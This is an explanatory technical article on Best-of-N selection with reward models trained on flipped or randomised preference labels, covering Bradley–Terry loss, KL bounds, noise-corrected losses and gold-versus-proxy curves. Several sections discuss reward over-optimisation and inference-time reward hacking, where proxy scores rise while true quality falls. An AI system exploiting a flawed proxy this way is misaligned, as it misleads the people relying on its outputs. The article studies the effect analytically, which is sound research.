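# Best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on corrupted labels

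## How Best-of-N selection uses a reward model

Best-of-N sampling (BoN) gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model scores each one, and the user receives only the response with the highest score. Developers usually train the reward model on preference labels, which are human judgements about which of two responses is better, and some of those labels are wrong. With enough wrong labels, the selected response is on average no better than one picked at random, yet its score still rises as N grows. Wu (2026) observed this in *Aligning to Illusions* after swapping half of the labels in a training set.

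### From pairs of responses to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response someone judged better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected such pairs at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sampled several summaries of each Reddit post, showed them to paid labellers two at a time, and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

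The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, converts comparisons between responses into scores. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that response w beats response l to σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. The difference r_w − r_l is called the reward margin. At a margin of 0, both responses are equally likely to win, and at a margin of 2, w wins about 88% of the time.

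To build the scorer, Stiennon's team took a language model that they had already fine-tuned for summarising and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole network to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs, with w as the preferred response and l as the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Training on a label therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected response's score, most strongly when the current scores disagree with the label. A swapped label reverses both changes, and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from a correct one. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still opens its chapter on reward modelling with Bradley–Terry, and Wu used the same loss.

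The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon's team shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. BoN uses only the order of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves every selection unchanged.

The learned score is a proxy reward that stands in for the quality people want. The gold reward is whatever standard is used to judge the selected response, such as a correctness check, a human verdict or a more trusted reward model.

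### One prompt, four responses

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe Best-of-N (BoN) as an algorithm that draws N independent responses from the base policy (the unmodified language model), computes the proxy reward of each, and returns the response with the highest reward. The language model's weights don't change.

Real scores make this concrete. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, print the answers that BoN selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", along with the score each received from a small proxy reward model and from a larger gold one. Suppose the base policy had written four of these answers in a single draw. (In fact they won at N = 1, 3, 10 and 30.)

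| Response, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Something with holes, for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |

BoN with N = 4 returns the answer about stirring, whose gold reward is −0.15. The random baseline is the average gold reward of the four responses, −0.05, which equals BoN at N = 1. The selection gain is the gold reward of the BoN choice minus this baseline. Here it is −0.10, so the reward model's choice was slightly worse than a random pick would be on average. Selecting by gold reward would have returned the sponge answer, for a gain of 0.54. By proxy reward alone, the selection looks successful, because the chosen answer scored 0.65 against an average of 0.18.

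The same four responses also show how selection would perform with smaller values of N. For N = 2, the proxy chooses from each of the six possible pairs, and the results are averaged. For N = 3, the same is done with the four possible triples.

| N | Average proxy reward of the choice | Average gold reward of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

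The proxy reward rises at every step, while the gold reward rises and then falls. But one riddle is weak evidence. Further down the same list, the gold reward recovers, reaching 0.55 at N = 30,000 with an answer about potholes, and Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions are much less regular than averages over many.

### How far selection moves the output

Many papers plot reward against KL divergence instead of N. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from the base policy's own distribution. For BoN the usual formula, which Gao and colleagues take from Stiennon's team, is

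KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with a natural logarithm. It follows from a short argument. Line up everything the base policy might write in order of proxy reward, and let u be a response's position in that line, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary response is equally likely to sit anywhere, so u has density 1. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near the top. The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over winning responses, and since log u averages −1/N for a winner, the formula drops out. It gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, about 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Once N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats.

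Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a reward that favours 1. Even if selection always produced 1, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long free-form replies generally meet this condition, but a two-word answer may not. Mroueh (2024) extended the bound to other measures of divergence in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

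The formula does not include the quality of the reward model. If an excellent scorer and a worthless one each give every text its own fixed score, both produce a KL of 3.17 nats at N = 64. The KL axis therefore measures how strong the selection was, but not whether it favored better texts.

### Why the top proxy score always rises

When one more response is added to N responses whose highest proxy score is M, the top score rises if the new score S is above M and otherwise stays the same. The average increase is the expected value of max(0, S − M), which is positive as long as the new response has some chance of beating the old best. That chance exists unless the scorer gives every response the same score, so the average top score rises with N for any other scorer, although the steps get smaller.

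The average top score rises with N even when the scores are unrelated to quality. If a scorer assigned each text an arbitrary but fixed number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average top score would be N/(N + 1), which is 0.50 at N = 1, 0.80 at N = 4 and 0.98 at N = 64. Over many prompts, the average gold reward of the selected responses would stay the same, although a chart of the top scores would look like steady progress.

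A more general result from Gui and colleagues leads to the same place. They write the average gold reward of BoN as

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average gold reward of responses at position u in the proxy's ranking. If Q never decreases as u goes up, V never decreases as N goes up. Now put the proxy reward itself in place of the gold reward. The condition holds automatically, because the ranking sorts responses by that very score. Mroueh, too, proves that BoN raises the selecting reward on average.

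So a rising proxy curve is not evidence of improvement. The curve rises whether the reward model is perfect, useless, or ranks responses in reverse order. Its steepness isn't evidence either, because doubling every score doubles the rise without changing which responses are selected. To find out whether BoN works, one has to measure gold reward and compare it with the random baseline.

### Three shapes of the gold curve

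When selection goes wrong, the gold reward can follow one of three courses as N grows.

As N grows, the average quality of the selected response can stay flat at the random baseline if Q(u) is constant, meaning that high-scoring responses are on average no better or worse than low-scoring ones. It can rise and then fall, as in the riddle, if fairly high scores go with better responses but extremely high scores go with worse ones. It can also fall from the start if higher scores go with worse responses throughout.

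When every answer is either correct or incorrect, an exact formula gives the change in accuracy from N = 1 to N = 2. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that are correct, and let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Two draws differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), and in those cases the reward model picks the correct answer with probability q, compared with ½ for a random choice. Accuracy therefore changes by 2p(1 − p)(q − ½). With p = 0.4, that is a gain of about 10 percentage points at q = 0.7, no change at q = 0.5, and a loss of about 10 points at q = 0.3. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this condition on q to determine whether accuracy initially rises or falls. At large N, the result depends instead on whether correct or incorrect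 answers dominate the very highest scores, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

Yano's group and Khalaf's group both sort BoN curves into four types: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Neither group includes the flat curve as a type. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, it is a borderline case in which correct and incorrect answers have identical score distributions, which they expect to be very rare in practice. Label corruption can bring the two distributions close to identical.

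The flat curve also does not meet strict definitions of over-optimisation, because the true reward never falls. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking at inference time by a threshold beyond which the true reward decreases while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep increasing. The well-known curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 do fall after a peak. A curve that declines from the start also fits the wording, with the threshold at N = 1, although Khalaf and colleagues list "immediate decline" separately. The flat curve shares the widening gap between proxy and gold reward with over-optimisation, but its gap widens only because the proxy reward rises.

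The best choice of N depends on the shape of the gold curve. If the curve rises and then falls, the best N is near the peak. If it declines from the start, the base policy with no selection is best. If it is flat, extra samples neither help nor harm. Calling a curve flat requires caution, however, because Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool of responses can rule out a turn at some larger N.

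### What "50% corruption" means

Experimenters corrupt preference labels in two ways, and the same percentage means different things in each.

One way to corrupt preference labels is to flip them. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of the training pairs. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, does nearly the same with one of its simulated teachers, which reverses each preference with a fixed probability. The flip rate is the share of labels that are flipped.

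The other way is to randomise a share q of the labels, replacing each with a coin toss. Half of the tosses match the original label, so the flip rate is only q/2. When fitting their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

| Share of labels randomised | Flip rate | Labels that keep their original answer |
|---|---|---|
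| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

"50% corruption" can therefore mean that half the labels were randomised, which leaves about three in four correct, or that half were flipped, which leaves the labels with no information. It would be alarming if BoN failed in the first case, but failure is to be expected in the second, because each label is no more reliable than a coin toss. Randomising can at most remove all the information from the labels, whereas flipping more than half of them makes them informative in the wrong direction. At 100%, a reward model would learn the original preferences in reverse.

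## What flipped labels do to a learned reward in theory

A short calculation gives the target reward margin between two responses for any flip rate between 0% and 100%. By this calculation, random flips don't change which response in a pair should get the higher reward until the flip rate reaches 50%. With limited data or a limited model, the learned reward can reverse the order at lower flip rates.

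### How flips shrink the margin

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the pair. A label can end up favouring A in two ways. Either the annotator chose A and the label stayed as it was, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the annotator chose B and the label flipped, which has probability e(1 − p). The share of labels that favour A is therefore

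p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so flips shrink every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses this kind of noise, mainly for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs and derives a reward from the change in its probabilities. The paper also extends its method to separate reward models.

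With enough labels on a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log(p′/(1 − p′)). For a pair with p = 0.8, that gives:

| Flip rate e | Share of labels favouring A | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

Below one half, the margin shrinks but A stays ahead. Above one half, 1 − 2e is negative and every pair reverses.

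BoN uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking them does not by itself change which response it selects. With unlimited labels on every pair, selection could therefore be as good at a 45% flip rate as with clean labels.

### When the order of responses survives

A reward model can order every compared pair correctly and still misrank the responses overall. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the scorer with the lowest loss ranks all the responses correctly, provided that any two of them can come up for comparison. But their proof relies on a result about classifiers, which can choose the best margin for each pair separately. A reward model must derive all its margins from one score per response, so the guarantee may not carry over directly.

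The simplest case in which random label flips preserve the learned ranking is a full tournament, where every pair of responses is compared equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their share of wins. Flipping each label with probability e changes a share w to e + (1 − 2e)w on average, which keeps the responses in the same order for any e below one half.

Flips do more harm when comparisons are sparse, because they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. At e = 0.1, a margin of 4.60 (p = 0.99) falls to 2.11, while a margin of 2.20 (p = 0.90) falls only to 1.52. For example, suppose four responses are linked by three comparisons. A beats C with probability 0.99, D beats C with probability 0.90, and B beats D with probability 0.90. Measured from C, the true scores are 4.60 for A and 4.39 for B, so A is slightly better. After 10% of labels flip, the fitted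 scores are 2.11 for A and 3.03 for B. The fitted scores still rank each compared pair correctly, but BoN would now choose B over A, and more labels on the same three pairs wouldn't help.

Real preference data look more like this chain than like a tournament. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the model has to link responses through features they share. A network that cannot fit every margin at once settles on a compromise, and flips change the terms of that compromise. Write l(d) for the loss at a margin d in the direction of the clean label. Since l(−d) = l(d) + d for the Bradley–Terry loss, the average loss after flipping is

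(1 − e)·l(d) + e·l(−d) = l(d) + e·d

The extra term penalises the model in proportion to its margin in the correct direction, so the penalty is largest for pairs that the model already orders correctly and with confidence. To reduce those margins, training has to change weights that also affect the scores of other pairs, which can put some close pairs in the wrong order.

Symmetric losses, which do not include the Bradley–Terry loss, avoid this distortion. In a symmetric loss, l(d) + l(−d) always equals a constant k, so the average loss after flipping is (1 − 2e)·l(d) + e·k. When e is below one half, this average ranks all candidate scorers in the same order as the clean loss does, however restricted the model is. Nishimori and colleagues recommend symmetric losses for this reason.

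### Why the advantage can vanish before one half

With finite data, the learned scores also contain estimation error. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) counts a pair as misordered when this error is larger than the margin and has the opposite sign. Flipped labels shrink the margins but not the error, so misordering becomes more likely.

If each label is flipped at random with probability e, keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Take a pair on which annotators are almost evenly split, with a probability p of preferring A. The share of n labels that favours A has a sampling error of about 1/(2√n), while flips shrink its expected distance from one half from p − ½ to (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Each label subject to random flipping is therefore worth roughly (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor in a formal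 bound for a loss that corrects for a known flip rate. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of judgements about chatbot answers, has 160,800 training pairs. If all its labels were clean to begin with, flips would reduce the equivalent number of clean labels as follows.

| Flip rate e | Worth of one label, (1 − 2e)² | Worth of 160,800 labels, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | about 102,900 |
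| 0.3 | 0.16 | about 25,700 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | about 6,400 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | about 1,600 |

These effective label counts are a rough illustration, not a prediction for any particular model. They are too high for clear-cut pairs. For a pair with p = 0.8 and a flip rate of e = 0.3, a standard measure of statistical information puts a label's value at about 0.11 of a clean label, instead of 0.16. Still, the table shows how an advantage could disappear in practice while the flip rate is below one half. At 45%, the effective count is below about 2,000 comparisons, a range in which Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing.

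Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of the same form for DPO and related methods. With n training pairs, they guarantee a low error rate on new pairs only up to a flip rate of one half minus a multiple of √(log n / n). That square root is about 0.08 for 1,000 pairs and 0.009 for 160,800. The multiple grows as the examples scatter more widely around their typical values, so the guarantee ends at a lower flip rate for more scattered data. The proof covers a simplified setting with one-token responses, examples that form two clusters, and a limited number of training steps. Even so, it explains why no single flip rate below one half is the point of failure for every dataset.

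Nishimori's team also measured the decline by training a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better one. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the network ordered 89.8% of test pairs correctly without added flips, 80.8% at a flip rate of 10%, 66.2% at 30% and 58.3% at 40%. With the best symmetric loss, accuracy fell from 92.2% without added flips to 70.8% at 40%, so changing the loss reduced the decline but did not remove it. Training ran for 100 passes over the data, which gave the network plenty of opportunity to memorise flipped labels.

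The effect of misordering a pair depends on the difference in gold reward between the two responses. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the reward lost by choosing the response the proxy scores highest instead of the truly best one. Their bound is proportional to the squared error of the scores raised to a power, which rises from ⅓ towards 1 as annotators' preferences become more clear-cut. A squared error of 0.01 gives 0.22 at the low end and 0.01 at the high end, before multiplying by a constant. Uniform flips move every preference probability closer to one half by the same factor. This leaves the power unchanged but loosens the condition behind the bound, because more probabilities lie within any given distance of one half.

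### Adding flips to labels that already contain errors

Experimenters usually add flips to human labels, and some of those were wrong already. Let e₀ be the original flip rate and s the rate of deliberate, random flips. The final label is wrong when exactly one of the two flips happens, because a second flip undoes the first. Its probability is e₀(1 − s) + s(1 − e₀), which rearranges to

1 − 2e_total = (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2s)

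If a quarter of the labels were wrong at the start, the totals would be:

| Added flips s | Total flip rate | Worth of 160,800 labels, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 40,200 |
| 10% | 30% | about 25,700 |
| 30% | 40% | about 6,400 |
| 40% | 45% | about 1,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The "uncorrupted" condition of such an experiment is therefore already noisy. By this rough count, the labels are worth fewer than 2,000 clean ones once added flips reach about 39%, compared with 44% for a dataset that started clean. Flipping each label with probability one half removes all the information whatever the original error rate, because one factor in the formula becomes zero.

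### What training learns from coin tosses

At e = 0.5, the labels are random, so a flexible model trained on unlimited data would give every response the same score. With a finite dataset, the scores differ because training fits chance patterns in the labels, and BoN picks the highest-scoring response however small the differences are.

Training a reward model on coin-toss labels, or on labels of which a randomly chosen half have been swapped, is equally likely to produce a scorer or its negative. This requires the starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the score, to come from a distribution symmetric about zero. Reversing every label in a coin-toss dataset produces another dataset that was exactly as likely. The same holds when a random half of the labels are swapped, because the other half could equally well have been chosen. If the final layer's starting weights are also negated,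 training on the reversed labels gives the same loss at every step and changes the rest of the network in the same way, so it ends with the negative of the original scorer. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, draws the final layer's starting weights from a normal distribution centred on zero.

Im and Li prove that, in their setting, the expected error on pairs is exactly one half when the flip rate is one half. Extending this result to selection gain is a deduction from the symmetry between a scorer and its negative, and no published theorem covers it. The deduction is exact at N = 2, because the scorer and its negative pick different responses, so their gains cancel and the average gain over training runs is zero. At larger N, the gains cancel if gold reward rises or falls steadily along the scorer's ranking.

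The gains from a scorer and its negative don't always cancel. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response, with gold rewards of 0, 3 and 0, so a random pick averages 1. At N = 3, a scorer that favours length returns the long response and its negative returns the short one, so both score 1 below the random baseline. When both extremes of a feature are bad, the average gain over training runs would be negative.

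Individual runs can have a positive or negative gain even when the average across runs is zero. The reward model in one run may happen to favour a surface feature, as Wu's model did with length after training with half the labels flipped, and its gain then depends on whether that feature correlates with quality. Repeating the training with new random flips and new starting weights would show whether such a preference is an accident of one run.

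### How much gain a given number of comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much any method could gain from M comparisons, however well it used them. In their model, each possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share a of all the responses admissible as answers (the paper writes p for this share). Whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. If selection moves the output by at most K nats from a base policy that ignores reward, then

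gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2aM)))

The gain is bounded by the smaller of two limits, which the proof treats separately. The KL limit relies on the base policy's responses having normally distributed rewards, so that only a small fraction of them lie far above the mean. A policy within K nats of the base policy can move only a limited amount of probability onto that fraction. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). For BoN with N = 1,000, K is about 5.91 and the limit is 3.44σ. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses by gold reward would gain about 3.24σ, so the KL limit is fairly tight.

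A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, of which about 2aM are admissible for a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. At best, a method can find the highest-reward response among those 2aM, and the largest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2aM)) on average. The data limit is log(1 + 2aM), which is 8.08 nats for 160,800 comparisons and an assumed a of 0.01. BoN reaches this limit at about N = 8,700, and further selection cannot raise the expected gain above 4.02σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 0.7 nats.

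This model assumes that rewards are normally distributed, but real rewards are not exactly normal. Aouad's team examined four prompts and found that, for all four, low scores stretched further from the average than high ones. More importantly, the model's responses share no features, so a label on one gives no information about a new one. BoN usually scores responses that were not in the training pairs, so a real reward model must generalise to them. The share a is a simplified representation of that ability.

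The upper bound is the same for perfect and noisy labels, so it cannot be used to find the flip rate at which selection stops working. At e = 0.5, labels in this model would be independent of rewards and the true gain would be zero for any method, but the bound would remain well above zero. The bound also levels off as K grows but never falls, so it does not describe over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues account for label noise in a companion result, a lower bound on what a good method can achieve. They construct a dataset of M comparisons in which about √(2M) responses are each compared once with every other, and score each response by its share of wins. With 160,800 comparisons, each of 567 responses is compared 566 times, enough for much of the noise to average out. They assume Bradley–Terry noise, which affects close pairs most, and the constant in the lower bound depends on how noisy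 the labels are. The same construction should tolerate uniform flips at any fixed rate below one half, given enough comparisons, because flips only rescale the expected shares of wins. In ordinary preference data, most responses appear in only one comparison, so the noise in an individual response's score can't average out this way. Even so, their experiments with noisy labels fit the predicted slow growth with M.

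### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is uniform and known, a modified loss can cancel its effect on average. For an observed label with margin d, Chowdhury and colleagues replace l(d) with

((1 − e)·l(d) − e·l(−d)) / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. For a pair whose clean label has margin d, the label is intact with probability 1 − e, and the numerator is then (1 − e)·l(d) − e·l(−d). The label is flipped with probability e, and the numerator is then (1 − e)·l(−d) − e·l(d). When the two are averaged with these probabilities, the l(−d) terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2e)·l(d). Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the clean loss, l(d).

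For the Bradley–Terry loss, the corrected version simplifies to l(d) − d·e/(1 − 2e). The second term rewards larger margins and offsets the penalty that flips introduce. Its size per unit of margin is 0.125 at e = 0.1, 0.75 at 0.3, 2 at 0.4 and 4.5 at 0.45. At one half, the formula requires division by zero, and no other formula could take its place, because the labels contain nothing to recover. (Above one half, it amounts to reversing the labels and correcting for the rest.)

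The correction removes the bias that flips cause but not the randomness. When the flip rate is just below one half, it multiplies small random variations in the data by a large factor. On a finite dataset, a flexible model can also lower the corrected loss without limit by growing more confident about labels it has memorised. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by bounding the model's parameters.

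Their experiments suggest that the correction can help at high flip rates. They trained reward models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with labels flipped at a rate of 40%, and then used reinforcement learning to train a language model against each one. The language model's reviews had an average gold reward, measured by a separate sentiment classifier, of 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the corrected one, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. The benefit for BoN is less certain, because uniform flips distort the size of margins more than their direction, and BoN depends only on direction. The correction would help BoN mainly where a restricted model or sparse comparisons cause distorted margins to put responses in the wrong order.

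### Flips that depend on the pair

The analysis so far assumes the same flip rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) instead gives each pair its own rate, which may depend on the length or difficulty of the responses. The formula for p′ still holds for each pair, but the overall flip rate no longer determines the outcome. Suppose 20% of all labels flip. If the flips are spread evenly, the margin of every pair with p = 0.8 falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If they all fall on one quarter of the pairs, those pairs have a flip rate of 80% and a margin of −0.75, while the others keep 1.39. A model with enough data would learn the wrong preference for that quarter, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce that error.

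Uneven noise can make the learned reward rank responses wrongly even when no pair has a flip rate above one half. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three responses whose true order is A, B, C. In one version, A beats B in 60% of labels, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%, so the majority is correct for every pair. If the true preferences were unanimous, flip rates of 40%, 40% and 12% would produce these figures. With 100 labels per pair, B wins 128 comparisons and A wins 120, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. A uniform flip rate below one half cannot cause this reversal when every pair is labeled equally often.

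The effect of uneven error rates also depends on why they are uneven. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality. If the error rate depends only on how close they are and stays below one half, a full tournament still produces the right order. Xing is more concerned with pairs with large but hard-to-notice differences in quality, such as when a fluent answer contains a subtle mistake. Annotators split almost evenly on these pairs, so the fitted model treats a large difference in quality as a small one.

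Corrections designed for uniform flips can fail when the chance of a flip depends on the features of the pair. Xu's team trained a one-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, after flipping pairs that a simulated noise model selected by their features. With 40% of the pairs flipped, ordinary DPO ordered 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, down from 68.2% without added flips. Accuracy with Chowdhury's correction fell from 70.1% to 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. A method that estimated a separate flip rate for each pair from response length still scored 70.8%, but it had an advantage in this test because the simulated flips followed measurable features of the responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also reject a uniform flip rate, and their method leaves out examples whose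 labels clash with those of similar texts.

Such methods work best when flips are easy to spot. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one setting of the method reversed 27% of the flipped labels when they were hard to distinguish and 85% when they were clear-cut, while discarding at most 0.05% of the clean ones. Xing proves that no such method can always tell from labels alone whether annotators clearly saw a small difference in quality or mostly missed a large one, because both can produce the same pattern of choices. Collecting more labels in the same way does not resolve the ambiguity.

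## What choosing the top score does in theory when the score is imperfect

BoN uses a reward model's scores in the same way regardless of why they are inaccurate. The selected response's average gold reward depends on how gold reward varies along the reward model's ranking. This average can be worked out without knowing anything about the labels.

### Scores that have nothing to do with quality

If proxy reward and gold reward are independent among the responses to a prompt, the selection gain is zero at every N. Best-of-N selects a response using only the proxy scores, which carry no information about gold reward, so the selected response's expected gold reward is the average for that prompt, which is the random baseline. This is true regardless of the spread of the scores.

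The independence has to hold within each prompt. A reward model might give high scores to every response to an easy question and low scores to every response to a hard one, with random variation around each level. If responses to easy questions are usually better, proxy and gold reward correlate strongly across the dataset. But BoN only compares responses to the same prompt, so its gain is still zero.

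A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose a response at position u in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, has a gold reward of (2u − 1)², so that both ends of the ranking are good and the middle is bad. The correlation between position and gold reward is zero. BoN matches the random baseline of 0.33 at N = 2, but reaches 0.40 at N = 3 and 0.94 at N = 64. If both ends are bad instead, BoN falls below the baseline by the same amounts. The gain is zero at every N only if average gold reward is the same at every position in the ranking.

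### Scores that are weakly related to quality

When proxy and gold reward are jointly normal, the selection gain has a simple formula:

gain = ρ · σ · m_N

Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward within a prompt, σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among the responses, and m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If proxy and gold reward are jointly normal, a response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above the mean has, on average, a gold reward ρσz above the mean. The formula follows because z averages m_N for the response that BoN selects.

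| N | m_N | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.05 | Gain at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51σ | 0.05σ | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88σ | 0.09σ | 0 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17σ | 0.12σ | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62σ | 0.16σ | 0 |

In this model, the proxy orders a random pair of responses correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. That gives a pairwise accuracy of 66.7% at ρ = 0.5, 51.6% at ρ = 0.05 and 50% at ρ = 0.

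More samples can't make up for a weak correlation. A scorer with ρ = 0.05 would need around 10²⁴ responses to match the gain that a scorer with ρ = 0.5 gets from four. A weak correlation is also hard to distinguish from none. At N = 64 and ρ = 0.05, the gain is 0.12σ, while the gold reward of a single selected response varies by about σ. An experiment would need about 290 prompts for the expected gain to be twice its standard error.

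The gain changes sign with ρ, so a correlation of −0.05 produces a loss as large as the gain from a correlation of 0.05. A reward model trained on labels assigned by coin toss could have either correlation by chance.

The proxy reward rises much faster than the gold reward. If each score is the gold reward plus an independent error, the gold gain is only ρ² times the proxy gain. At ρ = 0.5 and N = 64, the proxy reward rises by 4.69σ and the gold reward by 1.17σ. Khalaf and colleagues compare this gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

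When ρ is positive, the gold reward in the normal model never falls as N increases, but grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log N. The model can therefore produce a flat curve or a weak rise, but not over-optimisation.

### Why only the top of the ranking matters at large N

Curves with other shapes come from the earlier formula V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, where Q(u) is the average gold reward at position u. The formula holds for any scorer without ties. The weight is N · u^(N−1) because a response at position u is chosen if the other N − 1 all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N responses could be the one chosen.

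Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample. A new response changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It jumps past position u if the current winner is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new response is above u, which has probability 1 − u. The change in average gold reward is therefore

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the rise or fall in Q at position u. The weight u^N(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is 0.90 at N = 9 and 0.985 at N = 64. As N grows, each additional sample depends on a narrower band near the top of the ranking. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the base policy's responses with probability 47%.

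### A good ranking that loses to chance

Suppose a proxy ranks responses perfectly except for the top 1%, which are worthless. In numbers, Q(u) = u for positions below 0.99 and Q(u) = 0 above. The integral gives

V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1)

A perfect ranking would earn N/(N + 1), and the other factor is the penalty for the faulty top.

| N | Average gold reward of the BoN choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
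| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 69 | 0.488 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

The gold reward peaks at N = 9 and N = 10, which tie exactly. From N = 69 onward, it is below the random baseline of 0.490 and keeps falling towards zero.

This proxy does well on the usual measures. If each response's gold reward is exactly Q(u), the proxy orders 98% of pairs correctly, and the correlation between position and gold reward is 0.94. In the normal model, even a scorer with a correlation of 0.05 never does worse than chance. So neither pairwise accuracy nor correlation is enough to predict how BoN will perform at large N.

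Gui and colleagues propose measuring the tail excess instead, which is the average gold reward of the responses the proxy ranks highest, minus the random baseline. The result depends on how many top responses the average includes. In this example, the tail excess is +0.37 for the top eighth of responses and −0.49 for the top 1%. Someone planning to use N = 8 could rely on the first figure, but someone planning to use N = 100 would need the second.

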